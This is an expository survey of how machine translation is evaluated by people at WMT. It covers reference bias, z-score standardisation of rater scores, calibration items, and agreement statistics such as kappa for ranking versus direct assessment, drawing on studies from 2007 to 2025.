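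Their statistical evidence was that pairs of raters who saw the same reference agreed more than pairs who saw different ones. The average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.197 for pairs with the same reference and 0.163 for pairs with different references. Ma and colleagues found errors in how the study had calculated the confidence intervals, and the corrected intervals overlapped. They also noted that raters who shared a reference had averages up to 0.97 apart, while the group averages were 0.76 apart, so differences between raters might explain the result.

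That second argument is less convincing, because an average over five people varies less than one person's average. A rough calculation from the ranges Ma and colleagues report suggests that the highest and lowest of the four group averages would typically differ by only about 0.3 if references had no effect. The original data are still some evidence of bias, at least on sentences chosen to reveal it. However, Ma and colleagues also ran their own experiment with DA and quality control, and found no significant bias.

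Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, had tried another approach on a small Russian–English sample. A bilingual editor made only the changes needed to correct each machine translation, producing a reference as close as possible to its wording. Workers then scored the translations against both these references and the usual ones. If differences in wording from the usual reference had been lowering scores, many translations would have scored well against the edited reference and badly against the usual one. Only a few did, and those were borderline cases.

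The same paper contains an example of a reference causing a wrong score. A system translated "A straightforward man" into Spanish as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both are possible translations, but workers gave the system's version only 43 out of 100. They answered the question correctly, since the two Spanish phrases differ in meaning. Careful raters may be able to ignore differences in wording, but they can't tell from the reference alone what else the source could have meant.

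### A large crowd and an opaque score

Birch, Abend and colleagues (2016), in *HUME*, raised two other objections. When they tried to use DA for translations from English into four languages, they collected ten judgements for most of the German and Romanian translations but too few for the Czech and Polish ones, and called this "a severe practical limitation of DA". The second objection was that DA returns "a single opaque score". For example, a score of 30 for translation C doesn't show that the problem is one wrong word.

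In their own method, HUME, an annotator divides the source sentence into units of meaning. A bilingual rater then marks each word or fixed phrase as correct, partly correct or wrong, and each larger unit as adequate or bad. The score is the share of units that are correct or adequate, with partly correct ones counting half. For C, the marks would show that "sauf" was the problem.

HUME scores correlated with DA scores at 0.70 for Romanian and 0.58 for German, so the two methods measure related things. HUME needs far fewer people, but they must know both languages. Birch and colleagues trained them for three hours, and a typical sentence took two to four minutes, not counting the time to divide up the source.

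The shortage of workers comes from relying on an online crowd, so an organiser who can recruit raters elsewhere can still use DA. The lack of detail is harder to fix because DA asks for a single number. Rankings don't show where the errors are either, but the error marks in ESA do.

### Later versions

In 2018 WMT tried showing bilingual raters the source instead of the reference, and in 2019 it adopted this for translation out of English. Showing the source removed the risk of bias towards the reference. It also let the organisers score the human translation as if it came from another system, which would be pointless if raters were comparing everything with that translation. But as Graham and colleagues had warned, most bilingual raters are not native speakers of both languages, and their skill varies.

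In 2022 WMT also introduced a version called DA+SQM, which added marks from 0 to 6 to the previously unlabelled slider, with descriptions ranging from no meaning preserved to perfect meaning and grammar. The labels were meant to help different raters use the scale in the same way.

Another change, in 2019, gave raters more context, because someone who sees a single sentence often can't tell whether "it" refers to the right thing. Raters read one system's translation of a whole document in order and still scored it segment by segment. But whole documents took up more of each set, so the sets no longer contained an equal share from every system. One rater might get mostly strong systems and another mostly weak ones. Knowles argues that this brought back the old problem of unequal opponents, because WMT's adjustment for strict and lenient raters doesn't distinguish a strict rater from one who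 happened to see bad translations.

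## Putting different raters' scores on a common scale

In direct assessment, a system's average depends partly on who scored its translations. Suppose two raters score two equally good systems, and the strict rater gives 50 out of 100 on average while the lenient one gives 85. If the lenient rater scores 60% of system X's translations but 40% of system Y's, X averages 71 and Y averages 64, a 7-point gap due entirely to the raters. In the 2016 trial that Bojar and colleagues report, the top two systems' raw adequacy averages were less than 7 points apart in every language pair.

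### Standardised scores

WMT's adjustment was to replace each raw score with a standardised score, or z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the raw score, m is the mean of the rater's scores, and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. A z-score of 1 means that a translation scored one standard deviation above that rater's mean.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
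| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 40, 50, 60 | 80, 85, 90 |
| Mean | 50 | 85 |
| Standard deviation | 8.16 | 4.08 |
| z-scores | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Subtracting the mean removes the difference in strictness. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in range, since the strict rater spread the translations over 20 points and the lenient one over only 10. (The table divides by the number of scores when calculating the standard deviation. WMT's software divides by one fewer, which would give −1, 0 and 1 here but hardly matters for a rater with a hundred scores.)

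A system's result is then the average of its z-scores. Knowles, who rebuilt WMT's calculation, notes that the rater's mean m and standard deviation s come from everything the rater scored, including hidden references and degraded translations. WMT drops raters who gave every item the same score, because their standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides by it.

### When raters see different translations

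The table is based on the assumption that the two raters scored equally good translations. If they were instead equally strict and the second rater saw better translations, the z-scores would be the same. Suppose the first rater's translations all came from system X and the second's all came from system Y. Both systems would then average 0, and a true difference of 35 points would disappear. Some comparisons would also be reversed, since X's best translation, with a raw score of 60, would get 1.22 and Y's worst, with a raw score of 80, would get −1.22.

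Knowles points out that when two raters score the same translations, a difference between their means must come from the raters, but when they score different translations, a higher mean could come from a more lenient rater, better translations or both. The rater with the higher mean could even be the stricter one, if the translations that rater scored were good enough.

An example from the same paper shows how a translation's z-score depends on what else the rater sees. A rater gives four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75, so each 50 has a z-score of 0. If a translation scored 0 replaces one of the 50s, the z-score of the other rises to 0.39, even though its raw score is still 50. If the replacement is scored 100, it falls to −0.39. Hidden checks can have this effect, because a reference raises the rater's mean and a degraded translation lowers it. That does little harm if every rater sees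 the same number of each, but in WMT's 2018 English–Finnish evaluation only about 47% of raters scored any hidden references.

Z-scores are a fair correction only if each rater sees a comparable mix of systems and of easy and difficult texts. Raters must also broadly agree about which translations are better, and each must score enough of them. If a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of their mean is 2.5 points for 100 independent scores and about 8 points for ten. Segments from one system's translation of one document tend to be similar in quality, so 100 of them give a less reliable mean than 100 unrelated sentences.

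### No absolute level

Suppose a rater adds a constant c to every score. The mean also rises by c, and the z-scores stay the same:

((x + c) − (m + c)) / s = (x − m) / s

Each rater's z-scores average 0 whether the translations were excellent or terrible. If every system improved by the same amount from one year to the next, the z-scores wouldn't show it. In 2016 the online service ONLINE-B had a higher z-score for Turkish–English (0.163) than for Romanian–English (0.129), but its raw average was lower for Turkish–English (57.1) than for Romanian–English (73.9). The z-scores show only that it was slightly further ahead of the other translations in Turkish–English than in Romanian–English.

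Raw and standardised averages can also put the systems for a single language pair in different orders. These are the top five for English–Russian in 2016:

| System | Average raw score | Average z-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PROMT-RULE-BASED | 69.0 | 0.258 |
| ONLINE-G | 63.8 | 0.101 |
| AMU-UEDIN | 63.4 | 0.084 |
| UEDIN-NMT | 63.2 | 0.062 |
| ONLINE-B | 62.5 | 0.092 |

ONLINE-B comes third on z-scores but fifth on raw scores, where it falls behind AMU-UEDIN and UEDIN-NMT. Strict raters may have scored more of its translations, which would make the z-scores fairer. Or its raters may have happened to see weaker translations from other systems, which would make its z-score too high. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to raters who use a narrow range of scores. We can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right. The differences are small, and that year's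 official relative ranking put all four systems below PROMT in a single cluster.

### Whole documents and unstable rankings

The original tasks were sets of 100 separate sentences, and nearly every task included every system. This was often impossible with whole documents, because many had more than ten segments and there could be ten or more systems.

Knowles counted how often systems appeared together in the 2019 English–Lithuanian tasks. Online-A and MSRA-MASS-c each appeared in 44 tasks. The human translation, which had the highest scores, was in 29 of MSRA-MASS-c's tasks but only 19 of Online-A's. A high-scoring translation raises the mean of its task and lowers the z-scores of the other translations in it, so MSRA-MASS-c was at a disadvantage.

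The effect is strongest when the mean comes from a single task. For translation out of English in 2020, the released data identified the task but not the rater, so a rater who completed several tasks counted as several raters. The same person's score of 70 could become a different z-score in each task. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, compared individual raters' raw scores with z-scores calculated task by task. The rank correlation was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76. It would have been 1 if each rater's scores had been standardized with a single mean and standard deviation.

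To test whether this affected the results, Knowles took 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020, removed some of the translations and recalculated the z-scores. If standardising corrected only for differences between raters, removing one system should not change the order of the others.

| Translations removed | Separate sentences: order changed | Separate sentences: clusters changed | Whole documents: order changed | Whole documents: clusters changed |
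| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Removing translations also leaves less data for calculating each rater's mean, which might make the rankings less stable. Knowles therefore ran a second simulation that kept every translation but divided the scores of the human translations by 1.25, 1.5, 2, 4 or 10, as if a worse system had produced them. The whole-document rankings were again less stable than those based on separate sentences, although extreme changes affected both.

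One of the most dramatic cases was English–German in 2020, where changing the scores of the human translations reordered two systems whose own scores stayed the same. In the original ranking, the system from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) was slightly ahead of PROMT's, and the two shared a cluster. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 or 1.5 moved AFRL into a higher cluster than PROMT. Halving them put PROMT significantly ahead of AFRL. Dividing them by 4 or 10 put the two systems back in one cluster, with PROMT ahead.

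That ranking had only about 1,124 assessments per system, but the Chinese–English ranking had about 2,035 and was also affected. In the official results, VolcTrans was significantly ahead of every other system. As Knowles lowered the human scores, VolcTrans fell in the ranking and its cluster merged with the one below.

Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places, and the simulations can't show which order was right. They also measure only the arithmetic effect of standardising, whereas real raters might have scored the other systems differently if they had seen worse translations beside them. Still, the simulations are strong evidence that some published differences depended on how WMT had divided the work. Even small changes matter to researchers who test automatic metrics against these averages.

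Z-scores also don't correct for some texts being harder for systems to translate than others. In the English–Lithuanian data, some documents had high scores for most systems and others had low scores for most, while the human translation did well throughout. Because WMT didn't have every system scored on every document, one of two similar systems could be scored on harder documents than the other.

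### One rater for every version of a document

A simple model of a score shows how a better division of work would help:

score = system quality + ease of the document + leniency of the rater + chance

If one rater scores two systems on the same document, the middle two terms are the same for both and cancel when we subtract one score from the other. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors under MQM for 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, including a human translation for each language pair. Three raters judged every system's version of each document. With nearly 140,000 segment ratings, Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies that divided the work among raters in different ways.

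They then compared the simulated studies in pairs. If one study found system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, the other had to rank the systems in each pair in the same order, although its own differences didn't have to be significant. A single reversal counted as a failure. The stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons without a reversal.

Giving all versions of a document to the same rater roughly doubled this probability for English–German, compared with assigning translations without any such rule. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. Raters still saw one translation at a time, so this improvement didn't depend on showing translations side by side.

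Z-scores also made the rankings more stable, but the improvement was often small when one rater already rated every version of a document. It was larger when the work was badly divided among raters, and for English–Chinese it could make up for the lack of grouping. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly. Z-scores still help somewhat when documents are grouped, because without them a rater who uses a wide range of scores has more influence on the averages than one who uses a narrow range.

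The results were less clear on whether raters should have equal shares of the work. English–German rankings were more stable with equal shares, but English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. The English–Chinese raters agreed less about individual documents but more about the overall order, so a few raters who each judged many documents tended to reach the same result. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce the differences between raters.

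Knowles and Lo considered asking one rater to score all systems on the same text but rejected the idea as unfeasible, because reading the same sentence repeatedly is tiring. Riley's raters judged up to 15 versions of each document, which shows that professionals can do it, but the study didn't measure fatigue. It also used MQM, so crowd workers scoring with a slider may behave differently. A stable ranking also isn't necessarily correct, because a rater who prefers very literal translations will favour the same systems every time.

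### Shared calibration items

Another remedy is to have every rater score the same set of translations. WMT tried this in 2022 for six language pairs, with sets of up to 100 segments that all raters saw in the same order and context. Knowles and Lo analysed the results and could compare how raters used the scale without differences between translations affecting the comparison.

The raters used the scale very differently. One English–Japanese rater never gave less than 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another put nearly everything into three narrow bands, with 53 scores from 98 to 100, 31 from 66 to 69, and 14 from 31 to 34. Z-scores can adjust for the first rater's high mean and narrow range, but they can't turn the second rater's three bands into an even spread, because they only shift and stretch a set of scores.

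Stretching can also magnify tiny differences. The most extreme rater used only the five values from 83 to 87, and 51 of the 100 scores were exactly 85. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.8, so a one-point difference becomes about 1.3 standard deviations. For a rater with a standard deviation of 25, it would be 0.04 standard deviations. A point on the slider can be as little as six pixels wide, so a slight mouse movement could have a large effect on this rater's z-scores.

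Z-scores also don't make raters agree about quality. Knowles and Lo calculated the correlation between every two raters' scores on the shared set, and the median for each language pair ranged from 0.15 for English–Chinese to 0.55 for English–Croatian. Standardising each rater's scores wouldn't change these figures, because shifting or stretching a set of scores doesn't change its correlation with another set.

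Knowles and Lo recommend calculating each rater's mean and standard deviation from the shared set, then using them to standardise the rest of that rater's scores. Because everyone rates the same translations in the shared set, a difference between two raters' means can't come from one having seen better translations. Raters also kept roughly the same range and pattern of scores in their later tasks, which suggests that the shared set is a reasonable guide to how they score elsewhere.

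This is promising, but the study didn't test whether calibration makes rankings more stable. Scoring a shared set also takes time away from new material. The median English–Japanese rater scored 800 further segments, so a shared set of 100 was about a ninth of their work. For English–Chinese, the median was 3,600 and the share was under 3%. A random set may also be unrepresentative, as the 2022 sets included only 6 to 12 systems each. Knowles and Lo suggest deliberately choosing items that cover both good and bad translations.

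### Context and labels

A calibrated mean is useful only if the rater's standard stays fairly constant, but the surrounding text can shift that standard. The quality checks in 2022 repeated a passage with some of its segments damaged and others left intact. Knowles and Lo compared the two scores that raters gave to each intact segment. The second score was on average 0.3 points higher for intact segments that came before any damage, and 1.9 points lower for those that came after a damaged segment. One English–German rater gave the same segment 100 in the original passage and 67 after three damaged ones.

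The average effect is small, and it did not appear in the 2021 data or for English–Japanese in 2022. But it affects only the systems whose translations WMT happened to use for the checks, so Knowles and Lo advise leaving these repeated scores out of the system averages. A single mean and standard deviation for each rater can't correct for a shift that affects only parts of a document.

Labels on the scale are meant to prevent differences between raters rather than correct them afterwards. There is only weak evidence that the labels WMT added in 2022 do this. All the raters in the calibration study used the labelled scale, including the one who never gave a score below 52. Markings do influence raters, since those who grouped their scores tended to choose the five tick marks in earlier years and chose the seven new ones in 2022. However, nobody in that study scored the same translations with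 and without the labels. WMT's first five-point scales also had verbal labels, and raters still used them inconsistently. Knowles and Lo suggest that raters may need clearer instructions on how to use the slider, or worked examples with the expected scores.

### WMT's return to raw scores

From 2017 to 2020, WMT ranked systems by their average z-scores. The 2018 to 2020 results that Knowles examined also listed the raw averages. In 2022, the organisers tried to have every system scored on the same passages, one of the changes Knowles had proposed.

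By 2024 the WMT organisers had stopped standardising the official scores. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) calculate the result directly from the scores from 0 to 100 that raters gave under ESA. The organisers averaged these within each type of text, such as news or speech, and then averaged the types, so that the many short social media segments would not dominate. Raters scored all the systems for a language pair on the same segments, so the organisers could compare them with a paired test.

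This removes the problem of unequal texts and keeps the level of the scores, but it doesn't adjust for strict and lenient raters, whose differences still affect the result when different people score two systems on the same segment. Kocmi and colleagues also warn against comparing absolute scores across languages, because both the systems and the raters differ. The best scores for each type of text averaged 95.5 for English–Spanish and 90.9 for English–Chinese. Spanish may well have been easier, since a separate evaluation with MQM also found the best Spanish system close to perfect, but some of the gap could come from more lenient raters.

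## Do raters agree more when they compare than when they score?

Standardising scores corrects for strict and lenient raters, but not for disagreement about which of two translations is better. WMT moved from scores to ranking partly because its raters had agreed more often when they ranked than when they scored on five-point scales. When professional translators later compared translations side by side, ranking had a much smaller advantage.

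### Agreement corrected for chance

Two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement on categories, allows for this:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of judgements on which the raters agree, and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

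Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, calculated it for WMT's first trial of ranking. Raters who had compared the same two translations agreed on 58.2% of pairs. A comparison has three possible results (a win for either translation or a tie), so the organisers set chance agreement at one in three:

κ = (0.582 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.373

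On a widely used scale from 1977, kappas from 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", those from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and those from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Callison-Burch and colleagues call their 0.373 moderate, but on this scale it is fair. The labels are conventions, and by another rule of thumb, which Bojar and colleagues cite in their 2011 paper, a kappa below 0.67 doesn't support even tentative conclusions. Agreement between raters was not close to 0.67 in any WMT ranking campaign.

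### The 2007 comparison

More than 100 people took part in the 2007 evaluation, most of them campaign participants or volunteers. They scored fluency from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (flawless) and adequacy from 1 (none of the reference's meaning) to 5 (all of it). In a separate task they ranked translations of the same sentence. To measure agreement, the organisers drew 40% of the items from a pool shared by all raters and gave each rater 10% of the items twice.

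| Task | Raters agree | Kappa between raters | Rater repeats own judgement | Kappa for the same rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency score | 40.0% | 0.250 | 63.0% | 0.537 |
| Adequacy score | 38.0% | 0.226 | 57.4% | 0.468 |
| Fluency score, recoded as preferences | 52.0% | 0.281 | 69.0% | 0.535 |
| Adequacy score, recoded as preferences | 53.8% | 0.307 | 69.6% | 0.544 |
| Sentence ranking | 58.2% | 0.373 | 74.9% | 0.623 |

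Raters agreed more, both with each other and with themselves, when they ranked translations than when they scored them. If a lenient rater gives translations A and B scores of 5 and 4, and a strict one gives them 4 and 2, they disagree on both scores but both prefer A. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore converted the scores into preferences, counting equal scores as a tie, and measured agreement again. The results, shown in the recoded rows, help to explain why raters agreed more when ranking.

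Recoding the scores raised kappa to only 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy, compared with 0.373 for ranking. This closed about a quarter of the gap for fluency and half of it for adequacy. If raters had disagreed only about how to use the numbers, recoding should have closed nearly all of the gap, so the format of the labels explains only part of ranking's advantage.

Some of the rest may come from information that recoding can't recover. A rater who gives two translations a 4 may still think one is slightly better, but the recoded scores show a tie. The tasks also differed, since raters who ranked made one overall judgement, while those who scored had to separate meaning from style. Their fluency and adequacy scores were highly correlated, which suggests they found this hard. They also had no instructions on how to measure meaning, or on how many grammatical errors separated one level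 of fluency from the next.

The scoring screens also showed up to five translations of the same sentence, so seeing the alternatives can't explain the difference in agreement. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that many people were already using the scales to rank. The study is therefore weak evidence about direct assessment (DA), in which raters see only one translation at a time.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation*, point out that the new task replaced two judgements with one and also replaced numerical scores with a ranking. WMT therefore knew that the new method was more consistent, but not why. One of the changes could even have reduced agreement while the other raised it by more.

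### Ranking's later record

Agreement did not improve much after WMT adopted ranking. Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, list a kappa between raters of 0.37 for 2008 and 0.32 for 2009. For 2012 to 2016, Bojar and colleagues give these averages over all language pairs in their 2016 findings:

| Year | Kappa between raters | Kappa for the same rater |
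| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.407 |
| 2013 | 0.260 | 0.479 |
| 2014 | 0.367 | 0.522 |
| 2015 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| 2016 | 0.357 | 0.529 |

WMT included crowd workers' judgements until 2013 and used only researchers' from 2014, which may explain part of the rise in agreement between those years. The averages also combine language pairs with very different levels of agreement. In 2013 the kappa between raters was 0.168 for English–Czech and 0.299 for German–English. In 2014 the German–English raters apparently agreed slightly less with themselves (0.344) than with each other (0.368). This is hard to believe, and probably means that the repeated items gave an imprecise estimate.

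In 2007, raters contradicted another rater's preference on 42% of pairs, and their own earlier preference on 25% of the pairs they judged twice. Much of the disagreement between raters would therefore remain even if they all had the same standards.

### Similar translations and long sentences

Raters have little basis for ranking one translation above another when the two are almost equally good. Denkowski and Lavie attribute the lower agreement in 2009 to the growing number of similar systems. They give the example of three translations that differ in only one word. One system translates the word wrongly, another leaves it out, and a third leaves it in the source language. All three translations are clearly wrong, but there is no obvious way to rank them.

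The Czech–English results for 2016 are probably another example. Kappa fell from 0.458 to 0.244 in a year, and six of the twelve systems came from a separate task in which teams tuned the same kind of system in different ways. Those six systems had TrueSkill scores between 0.00 and 0.11, while scores for the whole language pair ranged from −1.48 to 0.62. A lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean raters have become less careful.

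Long sentences make comparisons harder too. Denkowski and Lavie report that raters who had to keep several long translations in mind broke the task into smaller judgements about phrases. How they did this varied between raters and could vary for the same rater. Bojar and colleagues excluded comparisons with the reference from the 2010 data and found that kappa between raters reached 0.4 only for sentences of up to about ten words. The median sentence had 20 words. In 2007, raters who ranked only short highlighted phrases had a kappa of 0.540, compared with 0.373 for whole sentences.

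Easy comparisons, such as those with the hidden reference, raise the kappa between raters. For 2010 it was 0.487 with the reference comparisons and 0.439 without them. Removing the reference from the rankings therefore lowers kappa even if raters judge the systems as before.

### Ties and the chance term

Kappa also depends on how we estimate chance agreement. If raters choose each result with a fixed probability, the chance that two of them agree is

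P(E) = P(first wins)² + P(second wins)² + P(tie)²

Callison-Burch and colleagues assumed that all three results were equally likely. But someone who picks at random from five ranks would give two translations the same rank only a fifth of the time. Bojar and colleagues recommended in 2011 that WMT use the frequencies in the actual judgements, where 16.8% of comparisons were ties. These are the results for the 2010 data, including the reference:

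| Assumption | Share of ties | P(E) | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three equally likely results | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.487 |
| Random choice from five ranks | 20% | 0.360 | 0.466 |
| Actual frequencies | 16.8% | 0.374 | 0.454 |

The 2011 paper gives the first and last kappas, and the middle one can be calculated from them. By 2016, WMT used the actual frequencies. Using the 2010 share of ties would lower the 2007 kappa for ranking from 0.373 to about 0.33, so the 2016 average of 0.357 may really have been a small improvement.

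The correction would probably lower the 2007 kappas for scores as well, since raters rarely use all five points equally often. Suppose they gave the five scores 5%, 20%, 35%, 30% and 10% of the time. Chance agreement would rise from 20% to 26.5%, and the kappa for fluency would fall from 0.250 to 0.18. The assumption of equal frequencies therefore doesn't seem to explain why ranking had higher kappas.

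The chance term matters most for raters who use many ties. Two people who call 80% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly would agree 66% of the time by chance. If they agreed 70% of the time, their kappa would be 0.12, but it would be 0.55 with a chance term of one in three. Even with the correct chance term, kappa doesn't show why raters agreed. Denkowski and Lavie warn that raters may all mark the same sentences as ties because they find them impossible to compare, which raises agreement but doesn't help anyone decide between the systems.

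Ties can also bring differences in strictness back into a comparison. Six people compared CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO on 63 sentences, and could choose a winner or call both translations fine or both wrong. The main developers of the two systems agreed on only 35 sentences. In 15 of the others, one developer called both translations wrong while the other chose a winner. Pairwise kappas ranged from 0.242 to 0.615, and all six raters gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences.

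### Agreement on a 100-point scale

Kappa is a poor measure for DA because it doesn't account for how far apart two scores are. Scores of 70 and 71 count as a disagreement, just as scores of 70 and 5 do. With 100 points to choose from, even raters who think alike will seldom pick the same number. Two other measures take distance into account. Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, and mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between their scores.

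An invented example with four translations shows why neither is enough alone:

| Scores from the first rater | Scores from the second rater | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 70, 50, 30, 10 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 90, 88, 91, 89 | 88, 91, 89, 90 | −0.8 | 2 |

In the top row, the raters agree perfectly about the order of the translations and the gaps between them, but one rater is stricter. In the bottom row, they agree that all four translations are very good but disagree about which is best. Correlation, like kappa, can therefore be low simply because the translations are similar, while mean absolute error can be low because everyone gives high scores. Neither pair of raters gives any translation the same score, so exact agreement would be zero in both rows.

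A third approach is to repeat the whole evaluation with new raters and correlate the averages. The earlier correlation of 0.9 between segment averages came from this approach. It measures the reliability of 15 judgements combined, so it doesn't mean that individual DA raters agree with each other more than individual rankers do.

WMT relied on the hidden checks instead of kappa for direct assessment in 2016. Graham and colleagues note that even experts may not agree much with each other.

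A rough calculation can put single DA scores and rankings on a similar footing. If two raters' scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and have a correlation of r, the probability that they prefer the same one of two translations is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The crowd results in the section on direct assessment imply a correlation of about 0.38 between single scores. At that correlation, two raters would put two translations in the same order 62% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.25 if there are no ties and chance agreement is one half. Knowles and Lo found median correlations from 0.15 to 0.55 on shared sets, which give kappas from about 0.10 to 0.37. Most of this range is below the 2016 average for ranking. The comparison is very approximate, because the raters were different and the formula applies to translations of different sentences, which may be easier to tell apart than several translations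 of the same one. Still, these results show no sign that a single DA score is more reliable than a single ranking.

### How disagreement can still give a stable result

Suppose raters prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, with no ties, and each judgement is independent. Two raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If chance agreement is taken as 50%, their kappa is only 0.04. Yet with 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of A's win rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so A is almost certain to finish ahead. With 100 comparisons, it is about 5 points, and A's lead is much less certain.

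Errors in individual comparisons largely cancel out when the comparisons are combined, as they do when scores are averaged. Agreement on individual items therefore measures how noisy the judgements are, and the number of judgements determines how much of that noise remains in the system's result.

Errors that raters share don't cancel out, however. High agreement doesn't show that these errors are absent, because raters with the same bias agree with each other.

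The 2016 campaign gives some evidence that the system results were more reliable than the individual judgements. Researchers ranked translations and crowd workers scored them for adequacy, and neither group agreed well on single items. But in the seven language pairs where both methods were used, Bojar and colleagues found correlations of 0.920 to 0.997 between the two methods' system results.

Some of these correlations depend heavily on one very bad system. For Russian–English the correlation was 0.961, but it falls to about 0.78 without ONLINE-F, which was far behind the others under both methods. PROMT's rule-based system came fifth under DA and ninth under ranking. The two methods agreed about which systems were strong and which were weak, but much less about the order of systems in the middle.

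Researchers who test automatic metrics on individual segments can't rely on this averaging. Denkowski and Lavie argue that scores have an advantage here. If two raters give a translation 40 and 80, the average of 60 may be closer to the truth than either score. If one rater prefers translation A and the other prefers B, a metric that scores one translation higher can match only one rater. Recording the conflict as a tie helps little if the metric almost never produces ties. Conflicting preferences are still useful for ranking systems, because a model such as TrueSkill treats them as evidence that two systems are close.

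### Ratings and preferences in other generated text

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) compared the two approaches on texts other than translations: Wikipedia articles with automatically chosen references to people, weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short descriptions of furniture and faces. In one version of each experiment, people rated one text at a time. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further if their preference was stronger.

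Belz and Kow measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters put the systems in the same order and close to 0 if their orders have nothing in common.

| Text | Quality judged | Agreement on ratings | Agreement on preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia articles | Clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 |
| Wikipedia articles | Fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 |
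| Weather forecasts | Readability | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Descriptions | Clarity | 0.471 | 0.573 |
| Descriptions | Fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 |

In all three experiments, raters agreed more on clarity when they gave preferences than when they gave scores, but the method made little difference to agreement on fluency. Perhaps people already share an idea of what good English sounds like, while clarity is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The only figures on self-consistency, from the Wikipedia experiment, show the same pattern. With preferences, W for repeated judgements rose from 0.528 to 0.691 for clarity and fell from 0.719 to 0.713 for fluency.

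The descriptions come closest to DA, because people rated them on an unmarked slider that recorded a score out of 100. Belz and Kow compared how much of the variation in scores came from the systems and how much from the raters, using F ratios, which are higher when a factor explains more of the variation. When people rated clarity on the slider, the F ratio was 6.4 for the systems and 13.1 for the raters. When they gave preferences instead, it was 46.5 for the systems and 1.3 for the raters.

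Belz and Kow see this as evidence against unmarked sliders. But the raters agreed fairly well about the order of the systems, especially for fluency, so their use of different parts of the scale caused much of the problem. Standardising the scores would remove that difference. A preference slider removes it automatically, because a strict rater has no reason to favour the text on the left over the one on the right.

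Other differences between the experiments make the comparison harder to interpret. The preference version had 3.5 times as many judgements for the descriptions, from 28 people instead of eight, and 2.5 times as many for the weather forecasts. The forecast ratings came from university staff and the preferences from students. The Wikipedia experiment was better matched, with ten students and 300 judgements in each version, and its results were mixed. But its preference version compared each system only with the original human text, so it didn't test how well people could compare two systems.

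### Professional translators and side-by-side judgements

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, ran a more closely controlled test with professional translators. They used news translations from WMT's 2023 campaign, 377 segments for Chinese–English and 104 longer ones for English–German. The raters, eight for Chinese–English and ten for English–German, regularly did MQM work and used three methods:

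- In pointwise MQM, they marked the errors in one translation at a time.
- In side-by-side MQM, they saw two translations together and marked the errors in both.
- In side-by-side ranking, they saw two translations and said whether one was better, much better or about the same, without marking errors.

The same three people judged every translation of a document under all three methods, so differences between raters should not explain the results. For each language pair, Song and colleagues chose five pairs of systems that an automatic metric could not reliably separate. High agreement was unlikely on such close pairs, but they are also where organisers most need reliable judgements.

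They turned all the results into wins, losses and ties and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle more than two raters.

| | Pointwise MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
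| Alpha, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Agreement was slightly higher for ranking than for pointwise MQM, by 0.020 for Chinese–English and 0.006 for English–German. The only large increase was for side-by-side MQM in English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors helped raters justify their preference, while those who only ranked had to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads.

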